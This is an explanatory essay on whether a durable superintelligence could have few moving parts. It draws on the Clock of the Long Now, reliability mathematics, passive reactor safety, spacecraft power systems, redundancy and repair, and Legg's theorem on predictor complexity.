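# Few moving parts: whether a long-lasting superintelligence can be simple

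## What does it mean to build something with few moving parts, and what would that mean for an AI?

The Clock of the Long Now is a mechanical clock meant to keep time for 10,000 years. Its designer, Danny Hillis, began thinking about it around 1990, after building the Connection Machine, a computer with 64,000 processors. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit set up around the project, has spent decades on it, and the first full-size version stands inside a mountain in West Texas. Engineers who want a machine to outlast them tend to give it few parts, slow motions and little need for outside help, and the Clock is an extreme case. AI developers have mostly gone the other way, towards very large systems that need constant attention. Could anyone follow the Clock's approach to build an AI far more capable than people, and would it still be useful?

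### The Clock and its rules

Hillis settled on five principles and derived working rules from them:

| Principle | What it requires | Rules that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | The Clock shows the right time for 10,000 years | Go slow; avoid sliding friction; keep out dirt and water; plan for storms, earthquakes and well-meaning visitors; give thieves nothing worth taking |
| Maintainability | People with bronze-age technology can keep it going | Use familiar materials; make parts easy to build; leave a manual |
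| Transparency | A careful observer can work out how it runs | Let people inspect it and rehearse its motions; expect it to stop and restart |
| Evolvability | Later generations can improve it | Separate the functions; keep the interfaces simple |
| Scalability | One design works from table-top model to monument | Make all the parts of similar size |

The principles ruled out many options. An early design page from the Long Now Foundation lists those Hillis weighed, with a short verdict on most. Solar electricity failed on maintainability, and atomic power failed on both maintainability and transparency. An atomic oscillator is very accurate, but Hillis judged it too high-tech to maintain. No single source of timing passed every test, so he combined two weak ones. A slow mechanical oscillator keeps time through bad weather but drifts, and the position of the sun corrects it when the sky is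 clear.

In the finished design, sunlight heats a chamber of air, and the expanding air moves a graphite cylinder. According to the Long Now Foundation, this movement winds the clock enough to keep the pendulum going for 500 years without a visitor. The same heat marks solar noon, which a specially shaped cam converts into clock time using corrections the designers computed in advance for the whole 10,000 years. The dials and bells move only when visitors turn a winder. The bearings are ceramic because metals that touch for centuries can fuse, and they run dry because lubricants evaporate or collect grit.

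The Clock synchronised itself with the sun for the first time at the summer solstice of 2025, but it is still not open. In the summer of 2026 the foundation reported that the project had passed to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and the Clock's main funder, whose team has yet to add displays and finish commissioning. In 2018 the foundation's director had forecast about one more year of installation and one of commissioning, according to GeekWire. The Clock is good evidence of how careful people design for the very long term, but it has hardly begun to run, so there is no evidence yet that the design works.

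### Four things that "simple" can mean

The Clock is not simple if you count its parts. Physics Today's *Time for the future* (2012) put the number at roughly 10,000, and some of the metal pieces have to bend a billion times. "Few moving parts" can mean four different things, and how simple the Clock is depends on which one you mean.

One measure of simplicity is the number of parts, and the Clock does poorly on it. Another is motion and wear, where it does very well, although even a tick every ten seconds comes to about 32 billion ticks over its planned life. A third is dependencies, meaning anything outside the system that must keep working for the system to work. The Clock depends on the sun, and on people only for its bells and displays. The last is ease of understanding, which Hillis made a principle of its own. Even there the aim was limited. Someone can follow every gear without taking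 in the whole, and in an e-flux interview with Axel, Hillis said he hoped visitors could never quite get their minds around the Clock.

These qualities trade off against each other. The solar synchroniser adds parts so that nobody has to reset the Clock. Ceramic bearings reduce wear, but no bronze-age smith could make a replacement. The safest gains come from passive mechanisms, which rely on constant physical conditions and need no power, control signal or operator. For example, the mountain keeps the shaft at about 55 degrees Fahrenheit all year, which protects the metal from cycles of freezing and thawing.

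### An AI system in four layers

A machine's moving parts are the components that move and can wear out. Most of an AI is software, which has no such components, so for an AI a moving part means anything that changes, or must act correctly, while the system runs. What counts as a moving part depends on the layer of the system.

The first layer is the code that trains and runs the model. Training code gives a neural network a large amount of text, measures how well the network predicts each next piece, and adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Running code uses the finished numbers to produce answers. Both can be very short. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt*, 200 lines of Python that train and run a small language model without any outside software library. Karpathy wrote that "Everything else is just efficiency,"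 which is a fair description of the algorithm. It also fits the scalability principle rather well, because microgpt is a table-top model of the systems that companies sell. But the script still needs a Python interpreter and a working computer, and nobody could train a leading model without the efficiency. The moving parts in this layer are the libraries, drivers and schedulers that the code calls as it runs, and every update to them.

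A neural network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what it does. The largest models have a trillion or more. If the developers stop changing them, the model is frozen, and its weights resemble the Clock's cam, which holds the results of earlier computing in a fixed form. Frozen weights do not wear, and although the disk that stores them does, they can be copied exactly. Even a frozen model is not passive, because the computer must still read and multiply the numbers correctly each time. It is also not very transparent. Hillis told Web of Stories, an archive of recorded interviews, that people know in principle how neural networks recognise objects but not in detail. Researchers have since learned to read parts of such networks, but nobody can inspect one the way a visitor inspects a gear train.

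A model alone only turns input into output. The scaffold is the ordinary software around it that supplies memory, tools and a loop in which to act. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven scaffolds, which it mostly calls "harnesses", nearly all of them for writing software. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has a core of about 100 lines: a loop, one tool, a list of messages and limits on cost and steps. The largest, OpenAI's Codex, has about 1.1 million lines. On a standard test of real software bug reports, Mini-SWE-Agent's developers reported a score of at least 74%, against 69.1% for Codex and 77.6% for a third system, OpenHands. The scores are much closer together than the sizes, though their order means little because the systems used different models at different times.

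Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the extra code goes into safety, user experience and ways of extending the product. A developer who cuts a scaffold down to 100 lines may lose little ability on the test, but also removes many of the controls over what the AI may do. The scaffold's moving parts are its loop, which has to stop at the right moment, its tools, which each have to respond, and its memory, which has to persist. The AI itself now changes some of these parts. Hermes, one of the eleven, writes new skills for itself, and Codex maintains a memory that carries over from session to session. Such an agent can behave differently next month even though its weights are the same.

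An AI's hardware has moving parts in the original, physical sense. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, put its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack into full production in 2026. One rack holds 72 graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic, and weighs about as much as a pickup truck. It contains 1.3 million components, 130 times as many as the Clock. Yet the engineers have also removed the fans, hoses and internal cables from the trays that hold the processors. A worker can assemble one of these trays in five minutes, compared with nearly two hours for the previous design. Staff can replace some of the networking trays while the rack runs.

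Much of the motion now happens outside the rack. Liquid cools the rack, so the building needs pumps, and the coolant lasts up to ten years. The rack also depends on more than 350 factories in 30 countries, and on 150 partner companies in Taiwan alone, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*. It needs a steady supply of electricity and people who know how to repair it.

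An AI's code and weights may not stay fixed. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as models modifying their own training process, data or architecture. The nearest mechanical equivalent would be a clock that recuts its own cam while it runs. The Clock's evolvability principle also allows for change, but people make the improvements from outside, on a machine they can inspect. In a self-modifying AI, the design itself is a moving part, and an error in one revision can carry over into the next.

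### Superintelligence, agents and tools

A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than people, or large organisations of people, across most cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, uses a very demanding definition. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and finish perhaps ten times faster. It must do this in virtually every domain, so AlphaGo, which beats everyone at the board game Go but does nothing else, does not qualify. The report also allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes its parts hard to count, because a million identical copies might be one part or a million.

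Superintelligence is a level of ability, separate from how an AI uses that ability. An agent takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. A tool AI answers or advises, and leaves decisions and actions to people. The tool needs less scaffold than the agent but, unlike the agent, it depends on someone being there to decide and act.

A bounded AI is one whose developers deliberately limit its domain, autonomy or ability to change itself. An AI confined to one narrow domain cannot be superintelligent, by definition, but the definition doesn't rule out a superintelligence that never acts on its own or never alters its own weights.

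### Two answers

The case that a long-lasting superintelligence could be simple starts with the layers that do not wear out. The learning algorithm fits in 200 lines. A scaffold can be tiny and still do serious work. The weights can stay fixed for as long as anyone keeps a good copy. Genewein and colleagues point out that an AI can outlast its hardware, because another computer can run the same program. Operators can also halt a digital system for any length of time and then resume it, which suits Hillis's rule about expecting restarts. The Clock needs extraordinary bearings because there is only one Clock. An AI's owners could treat hardware as scribes treated parchment and copy the contents before the material fails. Almost all of the system's complexity would then be in the weights, which would stay as fixed as the shape of a cam. The 1.3 million components of a rack would add to running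 costs but would not threaten the AI's survival.

The opposing answer is that the Clock's simplicity may not carry over to a superintelligence, because the Clock has only one task and its designers could work out most of the answers 10,000 years ahead. A superintelligence has to handle nearly every task, including ones nobody has thought of yet, in a world that keeps changing. To remain useful, it would probably need new information, new tools and perhaps new weights, all of which are moving parts. Copying it to new hardware assumes that somebody still makes that hardware, so it would still depend on the 350 factories. A company that froze and trimmed its AI would also have to compete with companies that did not.

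Hillis made transparency a rule for the Clock, but he also provides some of the best material for this side. In a 2016 essay that the foundation has republished, *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, he argued that once people build machines able to learn, adapt, create and evolve, they will have to move far from the understandable logic of traditional engineering. In one of his examples, simulated walking machines that evolved on the Connection Machine exploited a rounding error in the arithmetic hardware that the programmers did not know about. In a program that evolved this way, Hillis wrote, it may make no sense even to ask what a particular line is for. He therefore expects the most capable machines to be opaque. But the essay is much more about understanding than about wear or dependencies, and Hillis thinks that evolved machines may also have some of the robustness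 of living things.

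## Why do simple, passive designs usually last longer, and when do complicated ones match them?

Both of these answers rely on the assumption that simple machines outlast complicated ones, which engineers usually justify with a short probability argument. That argument holds only under certain conditions, and a designer who knows them can sometimes get around them. For example, NASA has piston engines in an Ohio laboratory that have run for more than 17 years without maintenance.

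### The arithmetic of parts

Start with a single part. Its hazard rate, written λ, is the chance of failure per unit of time for a part that has not yet failed. If λ stays constant, the chance of getting through any short interval dt is 1 − λdt, however old the part is. Multiply those chances together over a time t, let the intervals shrink towards zero, and the probability that the part still works is

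R(t) = exp(−λt)

A series system is one that fails as soon as any one of its parts fails, as a chain does when a link breaks. It works at time t only if every part works. When the parts fail independently, the probability of that is the product of their separate probabilities, and multiplying exponentials adds up the exponents:

R(t) = exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … × exp(−λₙt) = exp(−Σλt)

A very reliable part, with a yearly hazard of 0.1%, has a 0.905 chance of lasting a century. If a machine needs 100 of these parts to work, the chance that all of them survive the century is e^−10, or about one in 22,000. The machine lasts 10 years on average, compared with 1,000 for a single part. To give the machine a 0.905 chance of lasting a century, the builder would have to make every part 100 times more reliable.

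Over longer periods, parts would have to be unrealistically reliable. If all of the roughly 10,000 parts in the Clock of the Long Now were essential and nobody ever repaired it, each part's chance of failing in a given year would have to be about one in 144 million for the clock to have even odds of lasting 10,000 years.

The number of parts matters in the formula only through the sum of their hazards, though. A machine with one essential part whose yearly hazard is 10% has exactly the same prospects as the machine with 100 good parts. Removing 50 excellent parts therefore achieves very little if one bad bearing remains. The sum also leaves out parts the machine can do without, such as the bell on a clock that only needs to keep time.

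The formula also relies on failures being independent, but real failures tend to come in bunches, because a flood or a bad batch of steel affects many parts together. This makes the formula slightly too pessimistic for a series system, since one failure stops the machine and further failures on the same day do no extra harm. Bunching is a much more serious problem for a system with spares.

### Wear, and the evidence of old things

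A constant hazard describes accidents such as lightning strikes fairly well, because they hit new parts as readily as old ones. But the hazard for a part such as a bearing rises with age, because rubbing surfaces lose material, repeatedly bent metal develops cracks, and seals harden. Engineers call this wear-out. The part's chance of survival then depends on the total hazard accumulated over its life.

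Wear-out is easy to miss in a test. Two parts can each have a 99.2% chance of lasting ten years but very different chances of lasting a century. A part with a constant hazard has a 92% chance of lasting that long, while one that wears out, with survival probability R(t) = exp(−(t/50)³) for t in years, has a 0.03% chance. Someone who tested a dozen of each for ten years would probably see no failures and be unable to tell which was which.

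Passive designs therefore usually have fewer terms in the sum, and they avoid the rubbing and flexing that make a term grow. The second advantage often matters more over a century, and machines with moving parts can have it too.

Old things that survived can't show by themselves that simple designs last longer, because we don't see the ones that failed. People who argue for simplicity from history point out that some Roman bridges still carry traffic and that no engine is nearly as old. But suppose that ancient builders made 10,000 simple devices and 100 complicated ones, and that 1% of the simple ones and 5% of the complicated ones survived. A visitor today would find 100 simple devices and five complicated ones, and might well conclude that simple devices last longer, although the complicated ones were five times as likely to survive. To judge properly, the visitor would need to know how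 many of each the ancients built, and nobody kept those records.

Factors other than design also distort the sample of surviving objects. People melted down old bronze because it was valuable. The Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical calculator with at least 30 gears, probably escaped melting only because the ship carrying it sank, and it was a corroded lump when it was recovered. Many of the famous bridges have had centuries of repairs. Surviving structures show that a stone arch can last 2,000 years, but we can't tell from them how often one does, or how a more complicated design would have compared.

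### Passive safety in nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers have thought harder than most about the benefits of passive design. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying, and a cooling system has to remove that heat. An active system uses pumps, which need electricity, control signals and often an operator, while a passive one might use gravity to feed water from a tank above the reactor.

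The standard vocabulary comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) defines a passive component as one that needs no external input to operate. The drafting group had started with "no moving parts" but dropped it because it needed too many exceptions. For example, everyone agreed that a rupture disc, a thin plate that bursts when the pressure gets too high, was passive even though it moves. A check valve, which lets fluid through in only one direction, also works without power or signals, but some members thought it wasn't reliable enough to be called passive. The group decided to classify devices by how they work and to judge their reliability separately.

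They also found that passivity comes in degrees, and settled on four categories:

| Category | What the system may have | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | No signals, outside power, moving parts or moving fluids | The metal cladding that seals in nuclear fuel |
| B | Moving fluids | Water that circulates because hot water rises and cool water sinks |
| C | Moving mechanical parts, with or without moving fluids | A spring-loaded relief valve |
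| D | An outside signal to start it, with energy only from stores such as batteries or raised water | Control rods that drop under gravity after an automatic trip |

The IAEA warns that passivity "is not synonymous with reliability", and that a system in category A isn't necessarily preferable to one in category D. An active system with variable controls can also do its job much more precisely, which may be valuable during an accident. The only absolute protection in the IAEA's scheme is to remove the hazard. For example, a plant with nothing combustible in it can't catch fire. But the agency considered it impossible to remove every hazard from a power reactor of practical size.

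A known weakness of passive cooling is that the natural forces driving it are small. When buoyancy moves water around a loop, the driving pressure is the density difference between the cool and hot sides, multiplied by gravity and the height of the loop. A difference of 50 kilograms per cubic metre and a height of 10 metres give about 5,000 pascals, or one twentieth of atmospheric pressure. The main pumps of a large reactor supply roughly a hundred times as much, so they can push through a partial blockage or a pocket of gas that might stall a buoyant flow.

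Such forces may be too weak to establish a stable flow in accident conditions, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status Report on Reliability of Thermal-Hydraulic Passive Systems* (2024), which covers knowledge up to June 2020. Gas that does not condense can interfere with the condensation that the cooling relies on, and the water in a large pool can settle into hot and cold layers. The system can then fail even if every component is intact, and the series law does not account for that kind of failure.

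It is also hard to measure how often such a failure would happen. The agency's example of an easy case is an electric switch that fails three times in 1,000 presses, which makes it 99.7% reliable. Engineers can't run 1,000 accidents in a full-size reactor, so they have to rely on computer models and on experiments that are often small. The uncertainties in both can be larger than the failure rate being estimated.

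Even so, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts independence from outside power and operators as a major advantage of passive safety systems, and adds that they are cheaper and easier to maintain. It also reports that modern designers have successfully dealt with these difficulties in practice, and that regulators in some countries have independently checked their work. Interest in passive cooling grew after the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, in which a tsunami knocked out power to the pumps. Passive cooling would have removed the need for that power, but its designers would still have had to show that the water would flow without pumps.

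### An engine against a generator with no moving parts

Spacecraft provide the best test of whether having no moving parts makes a machine last longer. Probes that travel too far from the sun for solar panels carry plutonium-238, which gives off heat as it decays. Two technologies can turn this heat into electricity, only one of which has moving parts, and nobody can repair either one in flight.

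A thermoelectric generator has no moving parts. It uses solid materials that produce a voltage when one end is hot and the other is cold. The United States first flew one in 1961 and has launched 35 units, according to *Update on Stirling Radioisotope Power Systems Development at NASA Glenn Research Center* (Stang, Steiner and colleagues, 2025). The generators on the two Voyager probes were still supplying power more than 45 years after their launch in 1977. But the design is inefficient. The current model converts about 6.3% of the heat into electricity, so a standard plutonium module that gives off 250 watts of heat yields about 16 watts.

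A Stirling convertor is an engine that heats a sealed gas at one end and cools it at the other. A loose-fitting plunger called a displacer moves the gas between the two ends, and the changing pressure pushes a piston back and forth, which drives an alternator. NASA engineers have built a generator testbed with four of these convertors around a single heat source. Stang and colleagues report that in its first day-long run, in May 2023, it converted 16.8% of the heat to electricity. At that efficiency, the same 250-watt module would yield 42 watts of electricity. This compares an electrically heated laboratory rig with a flight-proven product, but the engineers had not yet optimised the rig, and a 2022 design for a complete generator reached 24% on paper. Even compared with the unoptimised rig, a generator with no moving parts produces over 60% less electricity from the same heat.

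The moving parts that provide the extra power would be expected to shorten the machine's life. Engines on Earth need oil and new parts because their surfaces rub, and *Dynamic Power Convertor Development for Radioisotope Power Systems* (Oriti and Wilson, 2018) describes this as the perceived drawback of moving parts in space. Its solution is to let the parts move without rubbing. NASA's *High-Efficiency Stirling Convertor Demonstrates Long-Term Performance* describes how flexure bearings do this. These springs bend easily in the direction the piston travels but are very stiff sideways, so they hold the piston in the middle of the cylinder without any contact. The gap between piston and cylinder is narrow enough to act as a seal.

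Two ways of ageing remain. The flexures bend on every stroke, so designers have to keep the stress low enough that the metal never cracks from fatigue. The hot end is under pressure at about 650 °C and slowly stretches, a process called creep, which limits its life. Engineers have established methods for handling both problems, although Oriti and Wilson point out that nobody has 20 years of creep data for the candidate alloys.

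Three convertors with flexure bearings, which NASA's laboratory started in the early 2000s, passed 17 years of running in 2024, the usual target for a mission (14 years of duty plus three in storage before launch). Another design, which floats its piston on a film of gas, has run for more than 14 years, according to NASA's *Dynamic Thermal Energy Conversion*. In 2017 engineers stopped a healthy convertor after 105,616 hours to take it apart. NASA's *Record Setting Power System Disassembled and Analyzed* reports that they found no fatigue or creep, but did find scratches and a little debris near the seals.

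The newest design, from the Ohio company Sunpower, runs at almost 100 cycles a second, or about 53 billion cycles over its planned 17 years. That is more than the 32 billion times the Clock will tick in 10,000 years.

The 17-year figure should be treated with caution. It comes from the three longest-running of the 16 prototypes and two engineering units that NASA's contractor built, so it has the same survivorship bias as the Roman bridges. Even if the three were a fair sample, their success would be compatible with a true chance of lasting 17 years as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Oriti and Wilson acknowledge this problem. A proper statistical demonstration would need tens of identical units, which no programme can afford. Engineers can't speed up the test, because a convertor only runs properly close to its designed frequency. They can only test individual parts under harsher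 conditions and calculate lifetimes from the results.

Unlike the thermoelectric generator, the convertor also needs an electronic controller that can withstand radiation, because if it loses its electrical load, the piston swings further and further until it hits something. Hon and Kirkconnell (2026), in *Stirling Convertor (Engine) Power Generation System*, describe an October 2025 test of a near-flight controller, the first with a real convertor as far as they know. The controller worked, but it used about 17% of the power at the highest setting and 70% at the lowest. The engine's design removes wear, but the engine still depends on electronics that have their own hazard rate. Sunpower's design also includes bumpers as a passive safeguard in case the load is lost.

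Only the thermoelectric kind has flown. In 2018 Oriti and Wilson wrote that no spacecraft had used a power convertor with moving parts, and in April 2026 Hon and Kirkconnell still described the first Stirling flight as a plan. NASA and the Department of Energy cancelled the most advanced Stirling project in 2013 mainly to save money, so the lack of flights doesn't show that the engine is unreliable. Similar machines have done well in space. By 2018, one mechanical cooler based on the same principles and the same kind of bearing had run for more than 178,000 hours, or 20 years.

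Spacecraft may soon rely more on moving parts for power. NASA (2026) aims to launch a reactor-powered spacecraft called Space Reactor-1 Freedom in 2028. Its power equipment will use a closed Brayton cycle, in which hot gas spins a turbine, according to EconoTimes' *NASA Taps Sierra Lobo for Power System on Nuclear Mars Mission* (2026).

### Spares, votes and repairs

Designers who can't remove a hazard can try to make the system survive it by adding redundancy, which means extra parts that let the system keep working after some have failed. One of the generator concepts that Oriti and Wilson describe has 12 Stirling convertors, each running at half power. If six fail, the other six go up to full power and the spacecraft gets as much electricity as before. Under the series law, having 12 convertors would make the generator less reliable only if it needed all 12 to work.

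How much redundancy helps depends on its form. Computers that control aircraft or spacecraft often use majority voting, where three units calculate the same thing and the system accepts any answer that two of them share. Let r be the probability that one unit works. The system works if all three do, with probability r³, or if exactly two do, with probability 3r²(1 − r). Added together:

R = 3r² − 2r³

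With r at 0.9 this gives 0.972, which is a clear gain. With r at 0.5 it gives 0.5, so the two extra units have achieved nothing. Below that, voting is worse than a single unit, because two dead units outvote one that works. Since every unit's r falls with age, any voting system that nobody repairs will eventually cross that line. The table shows what happens to units that each fail once a decade on average, next to a pair in which either unit can do the whole job:

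| Years without repair | One unit | Two out of three | Either of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 6.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The voting system lasts 8.3 years on average, compared with 10 years for a single unit. Voting suits a short flight during which a wrong answer would be fatal, but it is a bad way to make something last.

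The pair lasts longer, but perhaps not by as much as people expect. If each unit fails once a decade on average, it takes an average of five years for one of them to fail and ten more for the other, so the pair lasts 15 years, 50% longer than a single unit.

Repair changes this completely. Say that a maintainer fixes broken units at a rate μ, so that an average repair takes 1/μ. Call the average time to total failure T₂ when both units work and T₁ when only one does. With both working, a failure arrives after 1/(2λ) on average, which means that

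T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

With one working, the next event comes after 1/(λ + μ) on average. With probability μ/(λ + μ) that event is a completed repair, which brings back the two-unit state, and otherwise the last unit fails:

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)]T₂

Solving the two equations gives

T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²)

With no repairs, μ is zero and the formula gives the same 15 years. With repairs that take a week, μ is 52 per year and the average life is about 2,600 years, because the pair now fails only if the second unit fails during the week when the first is being repaired. The chance of that is about one in 520, and a first failure happens only every five years on average. Slower repairs reduce the average life to about 600 years if they take a month, and to 65 if they take a year.

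So a pair of mediocre machines with a good mechanic can outlast a superb machine that nobody maintains. This is probably the most important exception to the rule that simple things last longer, but it depends on the mechanic, the tools and the supply of spare parts all remaining available. If the organisation that does the repairs has a 1% chance each year of closing for good, the average life of the pair falls from 2,600 years to about 110, because the repairs usually end after about a century and the two units then last another 15 years on their own. Repair can add centuries to a system's life only if its maintainers last for centuries too, and the formula doesn't show how to arrange that.

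### When more protection stops helping

All of these figures assume that the units fail independently. Common-cause failures, in which one event or flaw disables several supposedly independent parts at once, limit what redundancy can achieve. If one failure in 20 in the pair with one-week repairs has a cause that disables both units, they will fail together once in 200 years on average. The pair then can't average more than 200 years, however quick the repairs are, and adding a third and a fourth identical unit wouldn't raise that limit.

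Software provides the clearest cases, because identical programs have identical bugs. On its first flight in 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a main guidance unit and a backup that ran the same code. Both received a number too large for the code to handle, and the backup shut down moments before the main unit did. Similarly, running a million copies of one AI protects very well against broken computers but not at all against a flaw in the weights they share.

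Passive systems can also fail together. Reactor designers rely on several independent layers of defence, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency asks whether a single physical phenomenon could defeat passive systems in more than one of them. If two layers depend on buoyant flow, the same pocket of gas might stop both. Designers usually address this by using different designs for different layers, which means more kinds of parts and more to understand.

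In *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are a normal property of systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't foresee and operators can't quickly work out. Tight coupling means that there is no slack between one step and the next. Perrow argued that small failures in such systems will eventually combine into a large one, and that safety devices can make things worse because they add more parts to interact. In 1966, a piece of metal that builders had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a late safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused some of the fuel to melt.

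Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that had far fewer accidents than expected. On the flight deck of an American aircraft carrier, jets land within metres of fuel, weapons and other jets, and much of the crew is young and changes constantly. The researchers found that several people check each step, even a junior sailor can halt a landing, and when something goes wrong, whoever knows most takes charge. They argued that organisations with these habits can run complex and tightly coupled technology very safely.

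Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories with the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many close calls, some involving the warning and safety systems themselves, and concluded that Perrow was closer to right. But a defender of the Berkeley view can fairly point out that no weapon had gone off by accident.

I don't think...

 the two sides disagree as much as they seem to, because they have different timescales in mind. A system with a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year has a 98% chance of getting through a 20-year study without one. Over a millennium, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The Berkeley methods also depend on large crews who train all the time, so they protect a system only for as long as somebody pays for that.

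A third limit appears even in a model with no people in it. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle modeled a forest as a 32-by-32 grid in which each site is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands somewhere on the grid, and the fire burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards. If a forester plants at random, the yield rises with the number of trees until they form one huge cluster, and then it collapses.

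A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do much better by leaving lines of empty sites as firebreaks that divide the forest into many small compartments where sparks are common and a few large ones where they are rare. Carlson and Doyle's procedure planted one tree at a time wherever it would raise the expected yield most, and reached yields above 0.9.

The same forest is fragile in ways that a random one isn't. A single tree planted in a firebreak lets fire through to the next compartment. If sparks fall evenly over the grid, some will land in the large compartments, which the forester left undivided because fires there seemed so unlikely. Carlson and Doyle concluded that designs tuned for expected shocks become extremely sensitive to unexpected ones and to design flaws. They said the model isn't a realistic picture of any particular system, but they saw the same pattern in power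 grids, computer networks and living things.

In *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures*, Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that complexity in advanced technology and biology arises mainly to provide robustness, and then creates new fragility. A simpler design is not always possible, because existing parts can only cope with so much. *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on biological systems, argues that a system can sometimes become more robust only by gaining new kinds of component, even though these may bring new weaknesses. In *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks*, Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that designers can't maximise both robustness and performance in networks with linear dynamics, where responses are proportional to disturbances.

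Managing the trade-off may sacrifice little yield, however. Carlson and Doyle noted that engineers commonly accept less than peak yield to gain some margin. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, calculated how much yield is lost when the forester strongly dislikes large losses. On a grid with 128 sites on each side, the yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with moderate caution and to 0.888 with more, and the forester eliminated the risk of losing the whole forest. Newman and colleagues conjectured that the cautious design would also cope better with misplaced trees and unfamiliar sparks, because its largest compartments are smaller. They warned that caution could reduce yield more in other models.

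That forester owns the whole forest and can accept a slightly smaller harvest. Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011), in *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, divided the land among many owners who each look after their own interests. As the number of owners grew, the firebreaks matched the pattern of sparks less closely. The forest still kept much of its robustness, partly because neighbours cooperated without any agreement.

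## Does a useful superintelligence have to be complex?

Those foresters could give up a little yield to get a safer forest. The builders of a superintelligence may not have a similar option. If no simple program can cope with a complicated world, a superintelligence has to be complex, whatever its builders prefer. There is a mathematical proof of something close to this, but its assumptions are far from real conditions.

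### Legg's theorem

The proof comes from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). Legg considered programs that try to predict each symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s from the symbols before it. A predictor has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gave the predictors unlimited time, memory and data, so the result holds however fast the computer is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. The sequence 010101… has a very low K because a one-line program can print it.

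Legg proved that no short program can learn every sequence whose complexity is n or less, because any program that can must itself have a complexity of about n.

The proof turns a predictor against itself. Take any predictor p and write a second program that runs p on the symbols so far, outputs the opposite of p's guess, and repeats this forever. The resulting sequence, ω, makes p wrong every single time. The second program consists of p plus a few instructions for flipping the guess. If those instructions take c bits, then

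K(ω) ≤ K(p) + c

Now suppose p can learn every sequence with a complexity of n or less. It can't learn ω, so K(ω) must be greater than n. Putting the two together gives

K(p) > n − c

For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 at first and after that always guesses that the last symbol will repeat. The flipping program outputs 1, so the next guess is 1 and the program outputs 0, and so on. This produces the simple alternating sequence 1010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. A better predictor would notice the alternation, but flipping its guesses would produce another sequence that it could never learn, and that sequence would be only slightly more complex than the predictor itself. Guessing at random doesn't help much, because a program can output whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess, which limits the predictor to about 50% accuracy.

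Legg also showed that a predictor doesn't need to be much more complex than n. It can run every program of up to n bits side by side, ignore those whose output doesn't match the data, and copy the next symbol from one that does. Some programs stall and never produce another symbol, and no general method can identify all of them in advance, so Legg's predictor also stores h, the number of programs that never stall. Once h programs have produced the next symbol, it stops waiting for the others. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs, so writing down h takes about n + 1 bits, plus 2log₂(n + 1) bits to mark where the number ends. For n = 1,000, the total is about 1,021 bits, plus a fixed amount of code.

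In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. Legg's last main result is that statements about powerful predictors are among them. A program could go through all possible proofs in order, looking for a proof that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, and output the first such predictor it finds. Apart from a short piece of fixed code, this program contains only the number n, which takes about 30 bits when n is a million. Anything it outputs therefore has a complexity of at most about 30 bits plus the length of the fixed code. But the theorem requires such a predictor to have a complexity of about a million, so the search can't succeed, and no such proof exists.

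Legg estimated that this limit takes effect when n is around 1,000, and 1,000 bits is only about one longish sentence of text. He concluded that beyond some point, researchers have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment, which is largely how AI companies work today. The limit applies to one very broad guarantee, though. Engineers can still prove narrower facts about a program, such as that it never writes outside its own memory, and these proofs are much easier for a small component.

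### Why real predictors might escape it

The theorem covers predictors that learn all sequences up to a given complexity, while a useful AI needs to learn only the ones that occur. The same paper shows that simple programs can learn some arbitrarily complex sequences. A program that always outputs 0 can learn any sequence that ends in endless zeros, even if it begins with a billion random digits. Another short program can learn any random string that repeats forever, using the digits it has already seen.

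A result later in the paper gives a stronger reason for doubt. Legg proved that one short program can learn every sequence that a computer can produce reasonably fast, meaning that beyond some point it takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to reach the nth symbol. This limit is so high that by the hundredth symbol it allows about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a machine doing a billion billion steps a second 40,000 years. The short program works like the earlier predictor but sets a time limit for each candidate, so it doesn't need h. Almost all the complexity that the theorem requires was in h, and h matters only for sequences that nobody could compute in practice.

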